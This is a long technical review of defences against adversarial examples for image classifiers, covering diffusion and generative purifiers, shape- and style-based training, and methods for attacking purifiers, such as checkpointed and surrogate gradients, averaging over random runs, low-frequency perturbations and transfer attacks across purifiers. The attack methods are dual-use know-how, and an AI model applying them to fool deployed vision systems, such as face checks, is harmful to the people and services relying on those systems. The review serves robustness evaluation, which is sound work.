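Neither classifier tests whether the purified face still looks like the same person. At t* = 0.5, with the noise schedule described earlier, DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of about 435 brightness steps when the faded image is scaled back to its original contrast, while the full brightness range is only 255 steps. The outline of a pair of glasses may survive this, but the small differences between two similar faces probably won't.

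### Keeping the coarse codes and resampling the fine ones

Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, try to keep only the information that the label depends on. They use generators with several latent codes, in which the early codes control the overall picture and the later ones control details. Because a perturbation is faint and local, they expect it to affect mainly the later codes. Their purifier works as follows:

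1. Blur the image slightly or add Gaussian noise. This step is optional.
2. Encode the image as N codes, e₀ to eₙ₋₁, ordered from coarse to fine.
3. Draw N new codes, s₀ to sₙ₋₁, at random, as if generating a new image.
4. Mix each pair: zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)eᵢ + αᵢsᵢ.
5. Generate an image from the mixed codes and classify it.

An α of 0 keeps the original code and an α of 1 replaces it. One schedule increases α in equal steps, αᵢ = (i + 1)/N. Another follows a cosine curve, αᵢ = [1 − cos(π(i + 1)/N)]/2, which keeps more of the original coarse codes. With 18 codes, the fourth has an α of 0.22 under the first schedule and 0.12 under the second.

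Serez and colleagues also searched for a good set of values with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next set to try. They scored each set by its accuracy on FGSM examples made against the classifier and an autoencoder with every α at zero.

They tested three tasks:

| Task | Generator | Classes | Side (pixels) | Latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | StyleGAN2 | 2 | 256 | 18 |
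| Identity | NVAE | 100 | 64 | 24 |
| Car type | StyleGAN2 | 4 | 128 | 16 |

Serez and colleagues used the smallest images for the hardest task, identifying people. They avoided StyleGAN2 for this task because its reconstructions weren't accurate enough. They describe their method as training-free, but this is true only if a suitable generator already exists. They themselves trained the NVAE, which has about 706 million parameters, for 600 passes through the data.

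How much the purifier can resample also depends on the task. In the gender test, the purified face often looked very different from the input, which would make it useless for identification. For the identity and car tests, Serez and colleagues capped α at 0.7 because higher values badly reduced clean accuracy under the fixed schedules. Every mixed code therefore keeps at least 30% of the original, including the fine codes, where they expect the perturbation to be.

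Their experiments give mixed support to the idea that the label depends on the coarse codes. They tried 512 random sets of α and measured the correlation between accuracy and how steadily α increased from coarse to fine. The correlation was 0.61 for identity, 0.27 for gender and 0.21 for cars, so the ordering explains about 37%, 7% and 4% of the variation in accuracy (the squared correlations). For gender, the optimised set mainly preserved the third, sixth and seventh codes. For cars, it preserved six codes, including the fourteenth of 16.

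In tests by Serez and colleagues, the attacker had full access to the purifier and classifier. The attacks were DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, with L2 budgets and gradients averaged over up to 32 random runs, and the results were plotted as attack success against perturbation size. On gender classification, TRADES, an adversarial training method, did best against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner but failed against AutoAttack. On identity and car classification, the best defence was generally ND-VAE, a purifier trained on adversarial examples, followed closely by the resampling method.

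These rankings come from 100 images per task, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Small gaps between the curves could therefore be due to chance. The α values optimised for gender also worked well against DeepFool but not against Carlini-Wagner, perhaps because Serez and colleagues chose them using FGSM.

The reasoning behind the method also has a weakness. A perturbation that is faint in the pixels can still change the coarse codes substantially, because the encoder is a neural network and small changes to its input can have large effects on its output. Resampling the fine codes does not undo a change to the coarse ones.

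### ShapePuri: varying appearance during training

Li and Kainz (2026), in *ShapePuri*, train a classifier to depend more on an object's shape and less on its colour and texture. They use five versions of each training image and add up the classifier's loss on each:

- the clean image
- an adversarial version
- the clean image with its appearance changed at random
- the adversarial version with its appearance changed at random
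- the adversarial version with its shape emphasised

To change the appearance, they pass the image x through a two-layer convolutional network r with new random weights each time. They then mix the output with the original in a random proportion a and rescale the result to the original's L2 norm:

m = a · r(x) + (1 − a) · x, and new image = m · ‖x‖/‖m‖.

This changes local colour and texture but leaves every object in its place.

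To emphasise the shape, they blur the clean image and use a brightness threshold to separate the object from the background. They calculate each pixel's distance from the object's edge, counting distances inside the object as positive and those outside as negative. They then scale these distances to a value S between −1 and 1 and multiply the adversarial image by 1 + 0.5S. This makes pixels deep inside the object up to 50% brighter and those far outside up to 50% darker.

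After training, the classifier receives ordinary images and none of these steps runs, so ShapePuri adds no computation at inference, but it also doesn't purify the images. It is a form of adversarial training with extra image variations, so a developer has to repeat it for every classifier. Li and Kainz list it as a hybrid.

They resized ImageNet photographs to 512 pixels a side, trained on 40,000 images from the validation set and tested on the other 10,000. With ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, they report 81.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and say this is the first defence to exceed 80%. Sampling error on 10,000 images is under one percentage point, so the main doubts are about the baselines and the attack.

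| Defence | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapePuri | ConvNeXt-L | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| ShapePuri | ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| OSCP | ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| DiffPure | ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 73.0% |
| MeanSparse (adversarial training) | ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 59.6% |
| Singh and colleagues (adversarial training) | ConvNeXt-L | 77.0% | 57.7% |

Li and Kainz claim that ShapePuri beats OSCP, the one-step diffusion purifier, by 7.45 points, but they compare ShapePuri on a large classifier with OSCP on a ResNet-50. When both use a ResNet-50, ShapePuri is half a point behind. Their 73.0% for DiffPure is also far above the 40.9% that Nie and colleagues reported, and closer to the 67.0% Nie and colleagues reported for an attack on the classifier alone. The DiffPure baseline therefore probably comes from an attack that didn't take the purifier into account.

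The comparison with adversarial training is more surprising. AutoAttack made ShapePuri's ConvNeXt-L misclassify about 3% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 24% for MeanSparse and 25% for Singh and colleagues' network. With a gap this large, it is important to know which weights the attacker used. Li and Kainz state that the attacking and trained models are the same, but elsewhere they describe them as having identical architectures, which could still have different weights. If the attacker used the original pretrained weights, the test measured only whether attacks on an undefended network also work on the defended one.

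Two of their other results would fit that explanation. Attacks made on a different network are usually much weaker, but when they made the attacks on ResNets, ConvNeXt-L's robust accuracy rose only from 81.6% to between 83.3% and 83.6%. Separately, a ResNet-152 lost less than two points of accuracy under a targeted PGD attack at 16/255, four times the main budget. By comparison, Singh and colleagues' network had only about 30% robust accuracy at 8/255, though under untargeted attacks. Repeating AutoAttack with gradients from the trained ShapePuri weights would show whether the explanation is correct.

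It is also unclear how much shape and appearance contribute. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 80.1% with the appearance changes alone, 80.3% with the shape version alone and 81.6% with both. Under Li and Kainz's two PGD attacks, the shape version alone was slightly more robust than the combination. Training on just the clean and adversarial images could account for most of the robustness, but they report no result for it. They also used the same types of attack for training and testing, so the results don't show how well ShapePuri handles unfamiliar ones.

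### Using style to make stronger training examples

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, also retrain the classifier, but they use style to choose the perturbation. ShapePuri changes an image's appearance visibly and at random. Naseer and colleagues instead pick an image from another class and move the training image slightly towards it, within a budget of 8/255. The perturbation reduces

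α · style loss + γ · content loss + β · label loss,

where α, γ and β are weights. The content loss compares the two images' features position by position. The style loss compares their Gram matrices, G = ffᵀ, where f holds the features from one layer of the classifier. A Gram matrix records which features tend to occur together, regardless of where they are in the picture, so it captures texture better than layout. The label loss pushes the classifier towards the other image's class.

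One gradient step produces the adversarial example. The classifier then learns to label it correctly, while a second loss keeps its features close to those of the original and far from those of another image. Using a single step shortens training, which took 11.6 hours on a V100, compared with 23.6 hours for PGD training.

On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet trained this way had 93.3% accuracy on clean images, 78.2% under 1,000 steps of PGD and 71.8% under a Carlini-Wagner attack. Among the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 models that Nie and colleagues listed two years later, the best one trained without extra data reached 65.2% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack would probably lower the 71.8% figure.

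When Naseer and colleagues used one loss at a time, the style loss gave the least robustness, the content loss gave more, and the label loss gave the most. Using all three together worked best.

The training may help more with ordinary changes in appearance. When Naseer and colleagues altered the contrast of CIFAR-10 images, their network classified 88.9% correctly, compared with 43.1% for one trained with TRADES. Across 18 kinds of image corruption, their network averaged 89.0%, compared with 86.3% for a normally trained one. DiffPure may not offer the same benefit, since its developers say that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and that it can't defend against colour-related corruptions. All of Naseer and colleagues' tests used 32-pixel images, so they are weak evidence about large photographs.

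### Attackers can use style too

Style-based defences assume that a perturbation's effect depends partly on the exact appearance of the image. Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, found evidence for this while trying to make attacks carry over to unfamiliar classifiers. They created stylised versions of a ResNet-50 by changing the averages and spreads of its early features, f:

new features = σ · (f − mean of f)/(standard deviation of f) + μ.

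μ and σ come from mixing the input's statistics with those of a random image and scaling the result. As two standard attacks progressed, the loss rose much faster on the original ResNet-50 than on the stylised versions. The attacks increasingly exploited how the original network responded to one particular style.

An attacker can correct for this by making the perturbation work across many styles. At each step, StyLess adds the gradients from 10 stylised networks to the gradient from the original network. Liang and Xiao tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They report that it improved transfer to both normally and adversarially trained classifiers.

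*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that changes the image instead of the network. At each step, a style-transfer network redraws the current adversarial image in several random styles. The attacker mixes these copies with the original, adds noise and averages the gradients. Against adversarially trained classifiers, the attack outperformed earlier input-transformation attacks by an average of 7.45%.

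Whether an adversarial image keeps its wrong label when its style changes therefore depends on how the attacker made the perturbation. VASA-Defense's detection rates come mostly from tests on attacks that optimise a perturbation for one image in one style. An attacker who uses StyLess to fool an unfamiliar classifier might also evade a style-based detector without knowing that it exists.

This is a prediction, because the style changes in the two attacks differ from the edits in VASA-Defense. A perturbation that survives new colours and textures could still disappear when StyleGAN2 redraws the whole face. The 16/255 budget is also larger than those used in many tests of defences.

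Changing an image's style can cause errors on clean images as well. Ge and colleagues had to fine-tune their style-transfer network because stylised images could mislead the classifier even when a person could still recognise the subject.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Largest images tested | Kinds of image | Retrain the classifier? | Did the attacker account for the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
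| StyleGAN2 inversion | 256 pixels | faces | no | yes, with approximate gradients |
| Resampling latent codes | 256 pixels | faces, cars | no | yes, on 100 images per task |
| ShapePuri | 512 pixels | general photographs | yes | unclear |
| Stylized Adversarial Defense | 32 pixels | house numbers, general photographs | yes | yes |
| VASA-Defense | 1,024 pixels, possibly shrunk for the classifier | digits, cats, cars, faces | no | only in separate tests, possibly without useful gradients |

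ShapePuri and Stylized Adversarial Defense need no generator, so developers could in principle use them on any labelled photographs.

The purification results are less relevant to face identification than one would expect from the image sizes, because the 256-pixel tests only involved recognizing glasses, smiles or gender. The only identity test of a purifier covered here used 100 people and 64-pixel faces, which have 1/256 as many pixels as an FFHQ portrait.

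## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

An attack can fail because the defence removed the perturbation or because the attacker couldn't work out which perturbation to use, and measured robust accuracy is high in both cases. Nie and colleagues measured 70.6% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 in 2022, but four later evaluations with better attacks put it between 46% and 48%.

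### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients without making the classifier more robust:

- A step such as JPEG's rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.
- A random step gives a different gradient on every run.
- A long chain of steps can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous.

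They found at least one of these in seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, and broke six completely and the seventh partly. Diffusion purifiers are random and involve a long computation. Kang, Song and Li (2023) report in *DiffAttack* that a gradient through DiffPure passes through thousands of layers.

A test is suspect if a single-step attack beats one with many steps, or if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, as happened with Defense-GAN. The attack's success rate should also rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited.

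In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences, even though most of their developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. The paper recommends designing a new attack for each defence, keeping it as simple as possible, and checking that a lower loss means a more successful attack.

### Why large images make attacks expensive

Software normally computes a gradient by storing the output of every layer as the network runs, then working backwards through the stored values. A diffusion purifier runs its network once per denoising step, so the memory needed grows with the number of steps.

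In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2 GB diffusion model at 256 pixels, where tracking gradients through just five denoising steps took up to 25 GB of memory. They studied protective perturbations, but an attack on a classifier has to get through the same purifier.

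At roughly 5 GB per step, DiffPure's 150 steps on ImageNet would need about 750 GB of memory. If memory use grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a single step at 1,024 pixels would need about 80 GB, which is all the memory on a standard H100.

Time is the other limit. A thorough attack might take 200 steps and average 20 random runs at each, which makes 4,000 purifications per image. At the 0.04 seconds per denoising step that Nguyen and colleagues measured, these would take about seven hours. Backpropagating through the purifier roughly quadruples that time if the software also has to recompute the forward pass. Attacking 512 ImageNet images would then take about 590 GPU-days, rising to about 26 GPU-years at 1,024 pixels. Processing images in batches would help, but few researchers would have enough computing power to run the full test.

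### Cheaper gradients and their errors

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier in the forward pass but usually computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This approximation suits light filtering much better than diffusion. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made BPDA attacks on one purifier and tried them on others. The attacks succeeded on 78% of images with a simple averaging filter but only 16% with DiffPure.

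The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used for DiffPure, computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. Memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes, but the attack is no faster. Although the method is exact in theory, in practice the numerical solver makes small errors, so the gradient can be for a slightly different path from the one the image took.

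In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) proposed attacking long purifiers through a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so the whole gradient fits in memory. The gradient comes from a shorter purifier than the real one, but it was still far more useful than the alternatives. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input, and DISCO is a purifier that doesn't use diffusion.

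| Defence | Earlier gradient method | Robust accuracy with it | With direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| DiffPure | BPDA | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |

A weak attack can also hide the effect of a bad design choice. GDMP's steering raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 90.0%, or to 93.8% with a different similarity measure. Under BPDA, the weaker attack, robust accuracy was about 75% without steering and with either measure. With surrogate gradients, it was 38.4% without steering, 24.1% with the first measure and 6.9% with the second.

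Lee and Kim found a similar problem with SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion. Against an attack using adjoint gradients, it appeared to raise the classifier's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%. An attack using direct gradients lowered that to 49.3%, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

Checkpointing avoids the approximation. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and stores only the image after each step. They then work backwards one step at a time, recomputing that step's layers, applying the chain rule and freeing the memory:

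∂L/∂xₜ₊₁ = ∂L/∂xₜ · ∂xₜ/∂xₜ₊₁,

where xₜ₊₁ is the image before a denoising step and xₜ is the image after it. Kang and colleagues kept memory nearly constant up to 1,000 steps this way, while storing everything ran out of memory before 30 steps on 32-pixel images in batches of 16. At 1,024 pixels even one step may be too large, so the attacker would have to divide the network itself into segments.

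Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the recomputed steps match the originals. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in earlier implementations. Rounding in a common software library could give the network slightly different time values during the backward pass. Some implementations didn't reuse the same random noise, which matters for purifiers with steering. None computed the gradient through the steering, which needs second derivatives that the software disables by default.

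The last fault matters most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide generation. Its developers reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8%, even when the system purified each image 128 times and took the most common label.

### Averaging over randomness

Whichever gradient method the attacker uses, a random purifier gives a different answer each time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over K runs:

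g = (1/K) Σ ∇L(C(P(x; ωₖ)), y),

where P is the purifier, C is the classifier, y is the correct label and ωₖ is the noise used in run k. The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With too few, the attack follows noise and the defence looks stronger than it is.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging can misdirect an attack because it mixes gradients from runs that are hard to fool with gradients from runs that are easy to fool. Their attack concentrates on the easier runs. When Kassis and colleagues repeated it with corrected gradients, it beat plain averaging on DiffPure by only three images out of 256. On GDMP it did worse, leaving robust accuracy at 25.4%, compared with 16.8% for plain averaging. The corrected gradients seem to have mattered more than the choice of runs.

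AutoAttack was the usual choice before these re-evaluations. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. It needs little tuning and lowered nearly all the published scores its developers checked. But it suits defences that always give the same output for the same image. Using surrogate gradients, Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD with averaging.

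One reason may be what an attack does after an early success. An image misclassified in one random run may be classified correctly in the next, so Kang and colleagues keep improving the perturbation after the first misclassification.

### Re-evaluating DiffPure

DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, adds a second term to the usual loss. At several points during denoising, this term pushes the partly denoised image away from the version that had the same amount of noise when the purifier was adding it. This gives the attack a signal that doesn't have to pass back through the whole purifier.

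The table compares it with Nie and colleagues' original results and with Kassis and colleagues' tests. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, except in the last column, where the attacker has no L-infinity limit. All figures are robust accuracy.

| Test set | Classifier | Original AutoAttack | DiffAttack | Correct in every run | Majority vote | Low-frequency attack, majority vote |
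|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.6% | 46.9% | – | – | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.3% | 45.3% | 17.2% | 39.5% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 40.9% | 28.1% | – | – | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 44.4% | 31.3% | 12.1% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 43.2% | 32.8% | 21.1% | 32.8% | 0.0% |

DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy by roughly a quarter to a third on both test sets. Other CIFAR-10 results agree closely. *ADBM* (2024), which introduces a rival purifier, reports 45.8% robust accuracy for a DiffPure-style defence under PGD with checkpointed gradients and heavy averaging. Kassis and colleagues lowered the best earlier checkpointed result from 62.1% to 48.1% by correcting the gradients, although they used only 10 attack steps.

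For the repeated-run columns, Kassis and colleagues purified each attacked image 10 times on CIFAR-10 and eight times on ImageNet. "Correct in every run" counts an image as safe only if the classifier was right each time. If an attacked image fools the system in 10% of runs, the system classifies it correctly in a single run 90% of the time, but in all eight runs only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. The 12.1% for WideResNet-50-2 therefore doesn't mean that the attack succeeds on 88% of single attempts.

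The right measure depends on how many attempts the system allows. A single run is the fair test for a login page that locks an account after one failed face check. If a spammer can upload the same picture repeatedly until it gets through, the stricter count is closer to the real risk.

A majority vote removes the advantage of resubmitting an image, but eight votes take eight times as much computation. On DeiT-S, voting kept 32.8% robust accuracy. DiffAttack with corrected gradients left 42.2%. Its extra goal made it weaker than ordinary AutoAttack with the same gradients, which is evidence for keeping attacks simple.

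Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. A diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker can use an accurate gradient to work out how to change its output, even though developers often assume that the model will pull any input back towards ordinary images. The researchers' theorem describes the attack as one on the diffusion model rather than on the classifier. It doesn't predict how far accuracy will fall, so the experiments are still the main evidence.

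The ImageNet figures may still be too high, because the attacks on larger images were weaker for reasons unrelated to the defence. Lee and Kim ran 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet, where they measured 38.7% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50. DiffAttack reduced robust accuracy to 28.1%. Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 random runs per gradient on CIFAR-10 but only 16 on ImageNet, because more wouldn't fit on a GPU.

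### Attacks that change broad areas

An L-infinity budget rules out some changes that people would barely notice, such as a gentle shift in shading across a cheek. Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack looks for changes like these. It adds a perturbation δ to the image and passes the result through a chain of smoothing filters. An ordinary filter treats every pixel alike, but here each pixel has its own weights, which the attacker adjusts to minimise

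ℓ(x′) + c · max(LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0).

The first term is low when the system gets the label wrong. The second applies a penalty only when the perceptual difference exceeds 0.05, a limit taken from earlier work on watermarks.

A diffusion purifier's noise hides fine patterns much better than broad ones. Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack reduced accuracy with DiffPure to 0% on all three ImageNet classifiers, even with majority voting. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure kept only 0.8% accuracy. Broad changes should also survive resizing and tiling better than fine ones, so the attack is especially relevant to large images. Kassis and colleagues didn't test it above the usual ImageNet size, however.

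These results aren't comparable with those at 4/255, and whether the changes are invisible depends on how well LPIPS matches human vision. *TARO* (2026) also reports 0% on CIFAR-10 for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack, and substantially better results for its own purifier. That test averaged over 20 random runs, compared with 128 in Kassis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, so a stronger version of the attack might do more damage.

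### One attack against many purifiers

In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported that hiding which purifier a system uses gives little protection. They attacked a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, using 40 steps of PGD and five random runs per step. They then tried the same images on eight other purifiers, without computing gradients through them or sending them any queries. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and every system used the same ResNet-50.

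| Purifier | Ordinary PGD on the classifier | Attack made on the small purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 80.4% on 500 images, which includes attacks on the classifier with no purifier. The average is 79.5% across the eight purifiers alone, and 72.6% across the five that use diffusion. Each attacked image took 2.3 minutes to make.

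An attack that never used DiffPure's gradients therefore succeeded more often than Nie and colleagues' original white-box attack, which succeeded about 40% of the time on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The test images differ, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

The attacker had the shared classifier's exact weights, which made the attack easier than one on a fully private system. This can't explain the whole result, since attacks made on the averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time with the same classifier. Purification itself may also have caused some of the errors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues say every system classified the images correctly before the attack, yet they list clean accuracies of 87% to 98% for the purified systems. If those accuracies were measured on the same 500 images, up to 13 points of the success rate for the averaging filter,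 and about five points for DiffPure, aren't due to the attack.

They explain the transfer by mapping which parts of a purified image still respond to small random changes in the input. The maps overlapped for every pair of purifiers, so a perturbation in the shared areas is likely to survive them all. This is a problem for defences that pick a purifier at random, as MagNet does with its autoencoders and Wang, Nepal and colleagues suggest for VASA-Defense.

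Wang, Zheng and colleagues extend the warning to adversarial training, but with much weaker evidence. Attacks transferred between four adversarially trained classifiers only 5.8% of the time on average. They only predict that future attacks will expose weaknesses in those classifiers together.

### A test procedure for large images

The steps below are in the order an evaluator would carry them out.

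1. State the image size and the budget. Give the size of the image the attacker submits and the size the classifier receives, because the system may shrink one to make the other. Name the norm, and scale any L2 budget with the side length.

2. Vary the size with the content fixed. Shrink the same large photographs to several sizes and use the same split for training and testing, as in the multi-resolution study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet changes too many other things.

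3. Measure clean accuracy first, with the defence switched on. For a detector, measure the false-positive rate on separate clean images. This also catches a purifier that erases the detail the task needs, before anyone spends months of GPU time attacking it.

4. Attack the whole system, including resizing, tiling, purification, detection and classification. An attack on a detector succeeds only if the image gets past it and still receives a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors this way, whereas the adaptive tests of VASA-Defense may have had no useful gradient.

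5. Check the gradient. Shorten the purifier to two or three steps so that everything fits in memory, compute the gradient directly, and compare it with the one from checkpointing or the adjoint method using the same random noise. A mismatch means that later results can't be trusted.

6. Raise the number of attack steps until success stops rising, then do the same for random runs and restarts. Report the results at each setting, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. Try surrogates of different lengths too. When Lee and Kim's defence purified each image five times in a row, an attack that modelled only three rounds worked better than one that modelled all five.

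7. Run sanity checks. With an unlimited L-infinity budget, the attacker can replace the photograph with one of something else, so robust accuracy should fall to almost zero. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. A high-confidence attack, which pushes the image well past the decision boundary, shows whether a detector catches only borderline cases. Square Attack and attacks made on a small purifier should do no better than the white-box attack.

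8. Decide how to count random outcomes before seeing the results. Report accuracy for a single run, and add a majority vote or repeated submissions if the deployed system allows them.

9. Report how many images were attacked and how the evaluator chose them.

The last step needs only a short calculation. If a share p of m randomly chosen images survives, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/m).

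For 60% robust accuracy on 512 images, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/512) = 0.042, so the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 64%.

| Images attacked | Margin at 60% robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 256 | ±6.0 points |
| 512 | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |

Papers sometimes report a much smaller margin that measures something else. Lee and Kim report 46.8% ± 1.4 for DiffPure, but the 1.4 is the standard deviation over five runs on the same 512 images. It measures the randomness in the defence and the attack, but not the uncertainty from testing only 512 images. To compare two defences, it helps to attack both on the same images and count the images on which only one defence fails.

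An evaluator without enough compute to run the full procedure at 1,024 pixels could run it at 256 and check the trend at larger sizes on a smaller sample of images. The attack should get the same number of steps and random runs at every size. Otherwise, the defence will seem to improve with size because the attacks got weaker.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Adversarial training is much easier to test than purification. The classifier always produces the same output for a given image and runs once per image, so computing exact gradients takes little work. Adversarial training adds computation mainly while the classifier is being trained. If each training image gets k attack steps, training takes about k + 1 times as much computation as usual, or three times with two steps and 11 times with ten. This happens once for each classifier, whereas a purifier adds computation to every image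 the system receives.

Lee and Kim compared both kinds of defence on ImageNet at 4/255, using the adversarially trained networks available at the time. The table includes the best of these networks, a ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, along with larger networks and purifiers from earlier sections.

| Defence | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues (adversarial training) | ResNet-50 | 63.9% | 39.1% | PGD, 20 steps |
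| DiffPure | ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 28.1% | DiffAttack |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | ResNet-50 | 70.7% | 42.2% | PGD with averaging, 20 steps |
| PuriFlow | ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 43.8% | DiffAttack |
| NADD | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 44.2% | AutoAttack |
| Singh and colleagues (adversarial training) | ConvNeXt-L | 77.0% | 57.7% | AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse (adversarial training) | ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 59.6% | AutoAttack |

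With a ResNet-50, the newer purifiers score slightly higher than adversarial training and lose less clean accuracy. However, their developers ran these attacks themselves, and DiffPure looked just as good until others attacked it. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L networks are about 14 to 15 points more robust than any purifier in the table, with similar or higher clean accuracy. Part of that lead comes from the larger, newer network, which isn't an option for a developer who must protect an existing ResNet-50.

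Adding purification to adversarial training doesn't necessarily help. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that had 69.0% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell to 58.2%, and to 53.0% when they doubled the number of noising steps. The purifier may have altered the images in ways the classifier hadn't learned to handle.

### Why purifiers don't fit on the RobustBench table

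RobustBench ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rules require a classifier with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier more robust. DiffPure breaks the rule on randomness. Defense-GAN and VASA-Defense also run an optimisation loop for every image.

Adding purifiers to the table would be misleading because AutoAttack is a harder test for adversarial training than for a randomised purifier. Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show this for two defences built on WideResNet-28-10.

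| Defence | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| DiffPure | 63.6% | 46.8%, with averaging |

DiffPure and adversarial training are level under AutoAttack, but DiffPure is 19 points behind under PGD. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, since it aims to list the best available estimate of each defence's robustness. A fair comparison would use each defence's lowest score under any valid attack, which here is 63.4% for adversarial training and 46.8% for DiffPure.
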